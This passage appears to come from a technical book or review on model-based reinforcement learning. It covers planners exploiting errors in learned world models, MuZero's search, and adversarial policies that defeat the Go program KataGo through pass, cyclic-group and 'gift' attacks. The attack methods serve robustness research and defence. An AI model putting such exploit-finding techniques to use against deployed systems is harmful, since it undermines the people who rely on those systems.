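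Taken literally, their first bound gave no reason to use the model. It was best at a rollout length of zero, because they had assumed that the model gets much worse as soon as the policy changes. They then measured the model's error on new policies and found that it grew more slowly when the model had more training data. With this measured growth in the bound, nonzero rollout lengths can be worthwhile if the model is accurate enough.

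### Accurate models that lead to bad plans

Researchers usually train a dynamics model to predict the next state, in the hope that better predictions will lead to better plans. Lambert, Amos and colleagues tested this in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), using 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a running robot. They compared each model's likelihood (how much probability it gives to the real next states) with the reward that a planner earned using it. Higher likelihood tended to go with higher reward when they measured likelihood on data from expert behavior, but they found no clear relationship on data from the whole range of states.

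They then looked for a model that predicts well but leads to poor plans. They started with a cart model with which the planner earned a reward of 176, and adjusted only the model's last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood improved slightly. A model with a good likelihood can therefore still have a serious flaw, but the result doesn't show that this is usual, because ordinary training doesn't search for harmful models this way.

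A flawed model can predict states that cannot exist, which causes a related problem with rewards. In *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, Talvitie (2018) studied a small game in which a ship fires at three targets. Each shot loses 1 point, a hit earns 10, and hitting the bullseye earns 20. The model predicts each pixel from an area around it that is too small to show how the bullet is about to hit the target, so it predicts a malformed explosion.

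A reward function that follows the rules exactly detects no valid explosion in this image, so it gives no points. In the model, shooting then seems to lose a point and gain nothing. The planner fails even though its reward function is correct in every state that can occur in the game. The error makes a good action look bad, so the planner isn't exploiting it.

Talvitie's remedy is to run the model and the game side by side with the same actions, and to train the reward function to give each predicted image, however malformed, the reward that the real game gave at that step. Planning with this reward function and a dynamics model trained in a similar way did about as well as planning with a perfect model.

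In another version of the game, the bullseyes moved from side to side. The model could not predict their movement but could represent everything else accurately. With ordinary training, the errors from this one limitation compounded until the predictions were useless within a few steps, and the planner failed.

### Longer searches in current world models

The dynamics models above are small by current standards. Many recent robotics models are latent world models, which predict a compressed description of the next camera image instead of the image itself. The planner searches for actions whose predicted outcome resembles a given picture of the goal.

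A common planner for such models is the cross-entropy method (CEM), which narrows its search round by round, much as TD-MPC2's planner does. In each round, CEM samples 300 action sequences from a distribution, then refits the distribution to the 30 with the lowest predicted distance from the goal. After 30 rounds, it returns the average of the final distribution. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) carried out the plan as it stood after each round to see whether more search helped.

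In Wall, a task where an agent must go through a door to reach the next room, the success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds. It fell to 39% after 30 rounds and 28% after 60, while the predicted distance from the goal kept falling. This is lookahead pathology without a tree. The extra rounds only compared more plans of the same length, so the decline must come from selecting among more plans, not from looking further ahead.

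Tian and colleagues also counted the problems that CEM had solved in some round but failed with its final plan.

| World model | Task | Solved problems that the final plan lost |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | 52% |
| LeWM | Reacher | 47% |
| LeWM | Cube | 16% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | 14% |
| LeWM | PushT | 8% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | 7% |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | 6% |
| DINO-WM | PushT | 0% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | 0% |

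A second planner, MPPI, lost between 7% and 68% in four further tests. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on the model and the task.

The researchers traced the failures in Wall to an error in the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions show it moving only one. The model learned both distances and underestimated how far an action moves the agent's position, so CEM chose actions that were too large. Fine-tuning the model on corrected positions raised the success rate to 82% and cut the share of lost problems to 5%. The same fine-tuning on the original data hardly helped, which is strong evidence that CEM was exploiting this error.

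They also measured how much of a plan's predicted advantage was real. When one plan scored better than another in round 10, 85% of the predicted difference remained on average when they carried out both plans. By round 20, only 44% remained. The search had already eliminated most of the real differences between plans, so it was selecting mainly on the model's errors.

These bad plans were hard to recognize from the model's predictions. In all but one of the failures in Wall, the predicted final state was as close to the training data as a real image would be. *World Models* had attributed exploitation mostly to states far from the training data, but here the planner found actions for which the model wrongly predicted an ordinary outcome. Restricting actions to the range in the training data raised success in Wall to 52% but lowered it from 64% to 61% in Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube.

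Tian and colleagues' own remedy checks whether a plan agrees with its predicted outcome. A small network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the total of the actions between them, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions add up to a different total. This raised success to 76% in Wall and 79% in Cube. It did not significantly help planners that lost few problems to begin with, and it lowered success from 67% to 52% on PushT with JEPA-WM.

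Most robots replan as they go, which gives them a chance to recover. In Wall, the standard procedure also stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse. With this procedure, CEM solved 88% of problems by its second plan. In Cube, replanning raised CEM's success rate only from 64% to 70%. All these tests took place in simulators, so they do not show how often the same failures would occur on physical robots.

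### Planning with gradients

CEM has to find the model's flaws by sampling, whereas a gradient-based planner calculates how changing each action would affect the predicted score and adjusts the whole plan to improve that score. Researchers use the same calculation to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network give a wrong answer.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how exploitation and compounding error reinforce each other in such planners. The optimizer proposes unusual action sequences that take the model into states rare or absent in its training data, and the resulting errors accumulate over the rest of the plan. The paper proposes correcting the planner's trajectories and fine-tuning the model on them, so that its training data includes the states the planner reaches.

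*Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) changes the optimizer instead. Its planner optimizes a plan's intermediate states as well as its actions. Small changes to those states can cause large, false improvements in what the model predicts next. The planner therefore ignores how the model's predictions depend on its input states and uses only how they depend on the actions. This keeps the planner from exploiting model errors by adjusting the input states, but it can still choose actions whose effects the model gets wrong.

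## MuZero: tree search inside a learned model

MuZero matched AlphaZero, which is given the exact rules, in Go, chess and shogi, and beat the best earlier program in 42 of 57 Atari games. This is surprising because MuZero's dynamics, rewards and values all come from learned networks, and in board games it runs 800 simulations before every move, which should make it especially prone to model exploitation. Either its search works well despite the model's errors, or something keeps the search from reaching them.

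### What the training leaves open

Each training example is a short stretch of a real game. The program encodes the first position as an internal state and runs the dynamics model through the next five moves of that game. The loss adds up three errors at each step:

$$\ell = \sum_{k=0}^{5} \left[\ell^r(u_k, r_k) + \ell^v(z_k, v_k) + \ell^p(\pi_k, p_k)\right]$$

Here $r_k$, $v_k$ and $p_k$ are the predicted reward, value and prior. The targets are the real reward $u_k$, a value target $z_k$, and $\pi_k$, the share of visits each action received in the search at that point in the game. In board games, $z_k$ is the final result. In Atari, it is the next ten real rewards plus the discounted search value of the state after them.

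The loss does not compare the model's internal state with the real one, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the transitions have no target of their own. Training therefore does not directly correct the model's predictions for actions that nobody took or for steps beyond the fifth.

A value-equivalent model predicts values correctly without reproducing the real states. A model is value-equivalent for a particular set of policies, and planning with it is guaranteed to find the best policy only if that set includes every deterministic policy. MuZero trains on games played by its own past policies, a far smaller set.

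Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that this kind of loss can favor wrong answers if the model samples random outcomes. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 1, and the model predicts these odds perfectly. Its sampled state matches the real one only half the time, so the loss compares each state's value with targets of 0 and 1 equally often. The loss is lowest when both states are valued at 0.5, which leaves a search unable to tell them apart. The original MuZero avoids this problem because its deterministic model predicts a single next state. In the example, that state would correctly be worth 0.5, but a plan could not respond differently to the two outcomes.

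### Searching much longer than in training

Schrittwieser and colleagues tested whether the trained program could make use of longer searches. In Go, it had trained with about 0.1 seconds of search per move. When they let it search for up to 10 seconds, it still played as well as AlphaZero with the same thinking time. Such searches look much further ahead than the five steps the model was trained to predict. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* that a smaller MuZero for 9 × 9 Go had an average tree depth of about 15 with 400 simulations and 30 with more than 10,000.

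The gains in Atari were much smaller. MuZero trained with 50 simulations per move, and its average score across the 57 games rose slightly as simulations increased to about 100, then leveled off and fell a little in the longest searches. It also played well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the prior.

Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go. Alternatively, the prior may have already learned most of what a search could find, leaving little to gain even with a perfect model.

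### When more search helped

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested both explanations by varying MuZero's search in eight tasks. Search helped mostly during training. Agents that trained with search but played without it kept a median of 90% of full MuZero's performance. The exceptions were 9 × 9 Go (56%) and Acrobot (33%), in which the program has to swing up a two-part pendulum and balance it.

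One experiment limited tree depth during training to between one and five steps, or left it unlimited, and measured how well the resulting prior played without search. Another gave fully trained agents up to 625 simulations per move, using either the learned model or an exact simulator. The table shows rank correlations with the score, where +1 means that more depth or more simulations always went with a higher score and −1 means they always went with a lower one. Correlations between −0.35 and +0.35 are not statistically clear.

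| Task | Tree depth in training | Simulations in play, learned model | Simulations in play, exact simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 Go | +0.96 | not tested | not tested |
| Sokoban | +0.59 | +0.72 | +0.95 |
| Acrobot | +0.55 | +0.77 | +0.82 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | +0.52 | −0.23 | +0.97 |
| Humanoid, standing | −0.01 | +0.32 | +0.48 |
| Cheetah, running | −0.14 | +0.25 | +0.76 |
| Hero | −0.27 | −0.12 | +0.08 |
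| Minipacman | −0.88 | −0.39 | +0.46 |

Deep trees helped most in Go and clearly hurt performance only in Minipacman, a simplified *Ms. Pac-Man* with random mazes and ghosts that move partly at random. Even in Go and Sokoban, agents trained with trees limited to two steps did reasonably well. The number of simulations in training mattered more than tree depth. Adding simulations raised scores in every task at first, but in many tasks too many simulations made the agent worse.

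In play, using 625 simulations with the learned model lowered the median score by 4.7 percentage points compared with the usual 50 or fewer. Using the exact simulator instead removed this loss in Minipacman and more than doubled the score in *Ms. Pac-Man*, so errors in the learned model were clearly limiting the search there. The doubling overstates what a better learned model could achieve, because the simulator also reveals when the ghosts will stop being edible. Across all tasks, the median gain from the simulator was only about 2 points, which suggests that the prior had learned most of what search could offer.

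Wang, Wang and Pajarinen (2026) found a similar pattern in *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning*. Their planner uses a MuZero-style search to choose subgoals in two problems: spreading influence through a network and planning routes on a limited budget. In the influence problem, raising the search from 50 to 200 simulations changed the average reward only from 322 to 324, within the margin of error. The planner also did nearly as well when it acted without search. Replacing it with a model-free method, however, cut the reward in route planning from 31.6 to 15.9. Wang and colleagues conclude that the policy and value networks absorb part of the benefit of search during training.

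### Accurate for familiar actions

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured the model's errors directly. They trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), landing a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and playing *Breakout*. They compared the rewards the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards those actions earned in the real task.

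The model's predictions for the policy that collected the training data were nearly perfect one step ahead but got worse with every further step, even within the five or ten steps used in training. The model was therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the agent's own policy.

He and colleagues next tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the model's error. Models from early in training also evaluated the agent's later, better policies inaccurately in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. This limits how far planning can improve a policy, since a search is unlikely to find a better one unless the model predicts that it is better.

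With a uniform prior, which treats all actions as equally promising, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and *Breakout*. With the learned prior, search improved on the prior's own play in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though by much less than with an exact model. In *Breakout* it never did better than the prior alone.

The test is harsher than normal play because He and colleagues replaced the value network with random rollouts inside the model. In Lunar Lander, these rollouts could last 128 steps, although the model was trained to predict only ten steps ahead. MuZero normally stops at a leaf and uses the value network, so it depends less on long predictions.

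Besides saving time, the learned prior can reduce the model errors that the search encounters. In Cart Pole, these errors were smaller when the search used the learned prior than when it used a uniform one. The learned prior imitates the policy that collected the data, so it favors actions the model was trained on. The penalty for departing from the prior, which Grill and colleagues identified in AlphaZero's search, therefore also acts as a rough penalty on model error.

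### Blurred predictions that still lead to good moves

Guei and colleagues asked why MuZero plays well even though its predictions deteriorate. They trained versions of it for 9 × 9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games, with an extra network that turns internal states back into boards or screens. In the board games, the decoded boards were clear for the first few steps and blurred by step 20. In Atari, small moving objects such as the ball in *Breakout* blurred or disappeared much sooner.

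Guei and colleagues followed real games and compared the values of predicted states with the values that the same network gave to the real positions. In Go, the predicted states' values were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging them over 15 or 30 steps was much more accurate than using a single value. In *Pong*, the errors mostly went in the same direction, so averaging made no difference, but the errors stopped growing after a while.

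The model could also evaluate some impossible positions correctly. In one Gomoku search, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the predicted value still favored Black. Across 500 games, predicted values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end of the game. Impossible positions made up a larger share of the tree in longer searches and near the end of the game.

These measurements miss two kinds of error. They cannot detect when the value network misjudges a real position, because that network is the standard of comparison. They also follow only the moves that the program played, so they miss errors on the unplayed moves that take up much of the search.

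In actual play, more simulations made the program stronger in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in *Pong*, where it already had the best possible score. In *Breakout* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the model was least accurate, performance fell once searches reached thousands of simulations, so averaging did not prevent lookahead pathology in those games.

### Robust or protected?

The Go results are the best evidence that MuZero withstands errors. The prior has less influence as a search grows. With MuZero's constants and scores from 0 to 1, a move with a very low prior needs a lead of about 0.09 to take over a Go search at 800 simulations, but only about 0.02 at 80,000, which is roughly a 10-second search. If the networks often overrated unlikely moves by more than that, MuZero should have fallen behind AlphaZero in the longer searches, unless AlphaZero's value network made similar mistakes.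 MuZero did not fall behind, so the learned dynamics seem to have added little harmful error in ordinary games of Go.

Outside board games, the evidence suggests that the prior protects the search from value errors. Besides the failures with a uniform prior, Hamrick and colleagues found that performance collapsed when they replaced MuZero's search with a breadth-first search, which ignores the prior and tries all actions equally. Performance collapsed even when the search used the exact simulator. In Sokoban, five simulations are enough to try each action once, and choosing the action with the highest value was much worse than following the prior. The value network must therefore have overrated actions that the agent seldom took, as in the Atari agents that Hallak and colleagues studied. However, the breadth-first search also used maximum values instead of averages, so the missing prior may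 not explain the whole collapse.

Retraining on real outcomes may protect MuZero too, but more in board games, where the value targets are final results, than in Atari. The Atari targets include the search's own value estimate from ten steps later, discounted by only 3%, so an inflated estimate can survive many updates.

Hamrick and colleagues' training experiments give some support to this explanation. Agents that used deep search only to compute training targets reached a median of 69% of full performance, and those that also acted on the search during training reached 90%. An agent that acts on its search observes the real results of the actions the search favors, which could correct its errors. However, it also reaches more rewarding states, which could explain the gain without any error correction, and the experiments do not separate the two effects.

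The protection is weaker in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, more search helped slightly up to 125 simulations, but then scores dropped sharply. With the exact simulator, search helped more, but scores still began to fall at 3,125 simulations. The simulator made no errors, so this decline must have come from the value network and the prior, which had not trained on those mazes.

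## Adversaries that beat KataGo

MuZero agents did worse in mazes they had never trained on, even though nobody had chosen those mazes to cause errors. In a board game, an opponent can deliberately steer play toward positions that the program's evaluator misjudges. The opponent's moves, rather than the program's own search for high scores, then lead the program to these errors, and its search has to correct them in time.

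An adversarial policy is an opponent trained to defeat one particular program, not to play well in general. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained several against KataGo for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It had played about 57 million games against itself, and self-play should expose any weakness that is easy to find.

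### Training an opponent for one program

The researchers call the program under attack the victim. The victim's network stays fixed, and in a game the adversary can only place stones or pass. The adversary can run the victim's network on any position but cannot read its weights. Anyone who downloads KataGo has at least this much access.

The training resembles AlphaZero's, except that the adversary plays against the victim instead of itself and learns only from its own moves. During search, AlphaZero uses its own network to guide the moves of both sides, whereas the adversary uses its own network only on its own turns and samples the victim's moves from the victim's policy prior. It therefore plans against the replies that KataGo is likely to make, including bad ones.

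Suppose a trap has one good answer, and KataGo's prior gives this answer a probability of 10% and a losing move 90%. An ordinary search assumes good play from both sides, so it eventually settles on the good answer and abandons the trap. The adversary's search sends about 90% of simulations through the losing move, so the trap gets a high score.

Drawing the victim's moves from the prior models a victim that doesn't search. The researchers also built a version that runs a full search for the victim at each of the victim's turns. This version predicts KataGo's moves much better, but if KataGo uses 1,000 visits per move, the adversary's search takes about 1,000 times as much computation.

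The adversary's network starts with random weights, and a random player almost never beats KataGo, so the researchers used a curriculum. The adversary first played an early, weak version of KataGo without search, and moved on to a later version whenever its win rate passed 50%. Once it could beat the strongest network without search, the researchers increased that network's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move. The adversary used 600 visits per move and a small network that needs about a fiftieth as much computation per position as KataGo's.

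### The pass attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one color that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes its stones. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the board wins.

Human players usually agree at the end of a game on which stones are dead, meaning their owner could not have saved them, and remove them without playing out the capture. The computer rules in these matches have no such step. An empty area that borders stones of both colors normally counts for neither player.

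The first adversary exploited this rule. It secured one corner and left scattered weak stones in the rest of the board, which KataGo dominated. KataGo then passed without capturing those stones, and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Because the stones were still on the board, KataGo got no points for the areas around them. Without search, KataGo lost 1,047 of 1,048 games. In a sample of 250 games, its network gave it a winning chance above 99.5% after its last move and predicted a lead of about 135 points. It then lost by 86 points on average. Training this adversary took about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation that went into KataGo.

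KataGo had trained under the rules of the match. David Wu, its creator, estimated that these rules accounted for a few percent of its training data, or up to 20% counting rule sets with only minor differences. The researchers had also switched off the features that make KataGo follow human customs. These facts count against the view, held by some people, that KataGo had lost on a technicality because a human might have passed there too.

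A little search removes this weakness. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of games, and with 32 the adversary could not exploit it. An adversary that modeled KataGo's search won 88% of games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16. Two passes in a row end the game, and the rules then give the exact score. Even a small search can therefore replace the network's estimate with the true result, so condition E fails.

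The researchers also patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had legal moves outside its own secure territory. The patched program won all 1,600 test games against this adversary and was about as strong as before in normal play. But the patch introduced a new weakness, because in some standoffs whoever moves first loses stones and passing is the only safe choice. Another adversary learned to set up such positions.

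### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a new adversary from scratch against the patched program. This adversary wins by capturing a cyclic group, which is a set of KataGo's stones connected in a ring. The ring surrounds a small group of the adversary's stones, and the adversary surrounds the ring from the outside.

In one game that the researchers analyzed, KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small square of stones in one quarter of the board, and KataGo surrounded it with a ring of stones. By normal standards, the square was dead. At move 74, the adversary started to surround the ring, which took more than 100 moves. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that even someone with a few months' experience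 might find. It played elsewhere instead, and lost the ring and the game.

In most of these games, KataGo predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before the end. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

To check that the ring itself causes the error, the researchers changed one or two stones in real positions so that the ring no longer closed. In one case, swapping the color of a single stone changed the score by at most one point and left the best moves and the fate of every group the same, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. Most of the difference inside the network appeared in a few channels of its 26th layer. Training on cyclic positions later changed the same channels.

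The table shows how the adversary did against the strongest KataGo network of 2022, without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

In all but the first row, KataGo was far stronger than any professional. The adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to train, which was first estimated at 14% of KataGo's own training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later gave a higher estimate of KataGo's training, which lowers the share to 10%. A version of the adversary with about half as much training won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

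### Why more search helps so slowly

At ten million visits, about 2,400 times as many as 4,096, KataGo takes over an hour per move on a fast home computer. The increase cut its losses from 97.3% to 72% of games, a gain of about 460 Elo points. Extra search normally helps much more. The researchers estimated that an earlier KataGo network gains about 834 points when its visits increase fifty-fold, and at that rate a 2,400-fold increase would add about 1,660. The trend may flatten at such high visit counts, and 50 games give only a rough win rate, but the difference is too large for sampling error to explain.

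Averaging probably does little to reduce this error, because the ring stays on the board in nearly every position the search evaluates, so most leaves share the same mistake. The search detects the danger only if it follows a line far enough to reach the capture, and KataGo's networks are unlikely to steer it toward such lines because they don't detect the danger themselves.

The length of the trap matters too. The researchers compared 25 games that KataGo lost using 1,600 visits per move with 25 that it lost using ten million, counting the moves from its last chance to save the game until the capture. The average was 6.4 moves at 1,600 visits and 8.4 at ten million, where the adversary had trained against much larger searches. The opponent sets up the loss far enough ahead that the search misses it, whereas in the horizon effect the program itself pushes a loss beyond its search depth.

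To find out how much search KataGo needed to find a saving move, the researchers took ten games it had lost with 1,600 visits and let it search longer from the last position in each game where such a move existed.

| Visits | Positions in which KataGo chose a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 of 10 |
| 50,000 | 5 of 10 |
| 250,000 | 7 of 10 |
| 500,000 | 8 of 10 |

Search therefore repairs the error in many positions, with up to 300 times the original effort. But these losses were against an early version of the adversary, which had trained only against small searches. The researchers also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits per move. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five when given a billion visits.

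The falling win rates depend on more than how well KataGo judges cyclic groups. The adversary's search assumes that KataGo does not search, so its predictions of KataGo's moves get worse as KataGo searches more. In 50 games that researchers examined against KataGo with a million visits, the adversary lost nine, five of them by making a mistake after reaching a winning position. When it ran a search to predict KataGo's replies, it found the right move in all five, in two cases with only 10 simulated visits per reply. A stronger attack would therefore have won more often. A larger search might also make KataGo less likely to build rings. The test on ten fixed positions avoids both problems and also shows that search helps.

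KataGo does better with more search, so none of this is lookahead pathology. The opponent's moves, not extra visits, bring the overrated positions within reach (condition C). Extra visits weaken condition E by correcting some of the errors in time, but when a ring takes eight moves to capture, even an hour of search per move is often not enough.

### Other programs and human players

The adversary trained only against KataGo, and its search predicted KataGo's replies even when it played other programs. It still won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two programs that top professionals almost never beat.

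Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack by hand. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo bot on the online server KGS, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. He also won after giving the KGS bot nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat any opponent almost every time. Other players have since used cyclic attacks on ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The attack therefore does not depend on one exact sequence of moves or on access to the victim's network during the game.

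Unlike Pelrine, the adversary is not a strong player. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the adversary by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. It also played over 2,300 games against the public on KGS in a month and earned a beginner's rank of about 17 kyu. In those games, it predicted its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo, which may have caused some of its losses.

A beginner beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Elo ratings place all players on a single scale of strength, so they cannot represent this cycle. The adversary's results against weaker versions of KataGo did not fit such a scale either. Partway through training, it consistently beat strong KataGo networks playing without search, while its results against a much earlier, weaker network got worse. The researchers think the weak network made many needless defensive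 moves, as beginners do, and that some happened to save its groups.

### Training on cyclic positions

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that about 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions with cyclic groups. Wu picked these positions by hand, including contrasting pairs such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. Wu wondered in a message to other Go programmers whether "that tiny rate" would have any effect.

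The defense worked against the existing adversary, which by May 2023 won only 5.9% of games against KataGo without search and none of 400 with search. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training against the new network, the adversary won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 when it used 100,000. The adversary still attacked cyclic groups, but it now built them at the side of the board instead of in the corner. Its win rate against the 2022 network fell from 97% to 56%.

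Tseng and colleagues tested later KataGo networks that had trained on more such positions, along with two defenses of their own. One was repeated adversarial training, in which an adversary and a defended network take turns improving against each other. The other replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer. They trained new adversaries against each defended program. The last column compares the computation used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it was built on, with that used to train the victim.

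| Defended program | New attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Repeated training | cyclic, from the last round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
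| Repeated training | cyclic, from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Repeated training | cyclic, new adversary | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack is the only one in the table without a cyclic group. KataGo adds a stone next to one that the adversary can already capture, so the adversary captures two stones instead of one. KataGo could normally take one stone back, but here that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary arranges the surrounding stones so that one of its dead groups comes back to life as a result. Giving up the two stones would gain KataGo nothing even if it could recapture. The mistake is more surprising because KataGo trained with the repetition rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids.

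When Tseng and colleagues told Wu about the attack, Wu checked older KataGo networks and found that they misjudged the same positions, so the weakness was probably not a side effect of training on cyclic positions. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May, the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero, measured over 200 games, and the cyclic adversary's at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then spent 293 GPU-days training an existing adversary further into a new cyclic adversary that built bigger rings. It achieved the 75% and 56% win rates in the table.

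### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Wu's method defends against attacks that people have already found, so Tseng and colleagues tried to find new attacks and defend against them automatically. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim, with 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. They then trained the adversary against the improved victim.

With 256 visits, the victim soon won over 95% of its games against each new adversary it trained on, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. But every new adversary attacked another variety of cyclic group, with a different size, location or shape of the stones inside. People find these variants about equally easy to defend against, because capturing the stones inside the ring is enough. The victim's network had apparently learned to recognize particular rings without learning the general rule.

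The new adversary in the table was never trained against the intermediate victims. It started from an early adversary that did not use cyclic groups, but it still learned a cyclic attack when trained against the final victim. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page of example games from the project, shows how the attack works. The adversary first gets the victim to form pairs of stones two spaces apart. These are normally efficient, well-connected shapes, but here they grow into a long ring. The victim eventually fills its own last spare liberty, and the adversary captures the ring.

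More search defeats this attack. The adversary's win rate drops from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, whereas the adversary from the last round still wins 42% at 65,536. The gift attack also weakens at high visit counts. A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the project, suggests that these two attacks resemble horizon errors, because they delay the collapse just long enough for the network to miss it. This fits the results, since a larger search can look past a short delay, but it doesn't explain why KataGo plays the losing move.

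The defense made the program weaker in ordinary play. The undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits. Training the adversaries also took 18 times as much computation as training the victims, which limited how many attacks the victim could learn from. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, because defending against any one known attack takes little computation. They suggest looking for faster ways to generate attacks, or training against a varied population of opponents instead of through self-play.

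### Is the type of network to blame?

KataGo and the other programs that lost to cyclic attacks use, or probably use, convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network combines information only from small neighborhoods of the board. Wu suggested that KataGo had learned a local method of judging whether a group is alive that fails for larger groups. A vision transformer can combine information from distant parts of the board in a single layer, so it might avoid the problem.

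Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer entirely through self-play. By their estimate, it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. Even with twice that many visits, it lost 78% of its games to an adversary trained against it. The original adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer when the transformer used 512 visits. The new adversary's high relative training computation in the table is misleading because most of it went into training the original adversary. The additional training took less computation than training the transformer did.

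Networks without convolution can therefore have the weakness too, although a much deeper transformer might overcome it. Tseng and colleagues describe a separate study in which a network that combined both designs resisted a set of cyclic positions better than a purely convolutional one but did not solve the problem.

That leaves self-play as the main suspected cause. Both players in self-play use the same network, so if it wrongly evaluates a ring as safe, neither is likely to attack it. The games then rarely contain a captured ring from which the network could learn. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has confirmed it by training an equally strong Go program another way and attacking that program.

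One question in the discussion at *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* is whether KataGo has one or two faults that more training could fix, or so many that a new adversary will always find another. The later results fall between the two. New adversaries kept winning, which is evidence against a quick fix. But nearly all of them used cyclic groups, and KataGo's 2024 network did better against its new adversary than the 2022 network had against the first one.

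### Measuring the worst case

A program's exploitability is the amount by which its worst possible opponent beats the result that perfect play would allow. In Go, if each side plays Black half the time, perfect play guarantees at least half of the points. An adversary with a win rate of $w$ therefore shows that

$$\text{exploitability} \;\geq\; w - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Exploitability cannot exceed 0.5, since $w$ cannot exceed 1. Results from the original cyclic adversary show that KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.47 at 4,096 visits and suggest that it is at least about 0.22 at ten million visits.

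Computing an agent's exact exploitability would require going through the whole game tree. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) estimates it from the results of an opponent trained with search and reinforcement learning. In small games, where the exact value is known, the estimates converged to it. In Go, the trained opponent won 90% of games against a copy of AlphaZero that played without search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits. Like the attack on KataGo, the method uses the victim's policy in the adversary's search and gradually increases how much the victim searches.

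Wang, Gleave and colleagues later estimated that the AlphaZero copy, at 800 visits, ranked anywhere from the world's top 300 players to slightly above the best human, depending on the comparison. The earlier result therefore left open whether a program far stronger than any human could be this exploitable, and the attack on KataGo showed that it could. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that both attacks rely on compute-intensive tree search, and presents a training-free method for finding adversarial situations.

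A program can be exploitable even if an adversary trained to beat it fails. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly, which made their victims look robust. The adversary from round nine then beat all of those victims, even when they searched heavily. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

### Is KataGo still superhuman?

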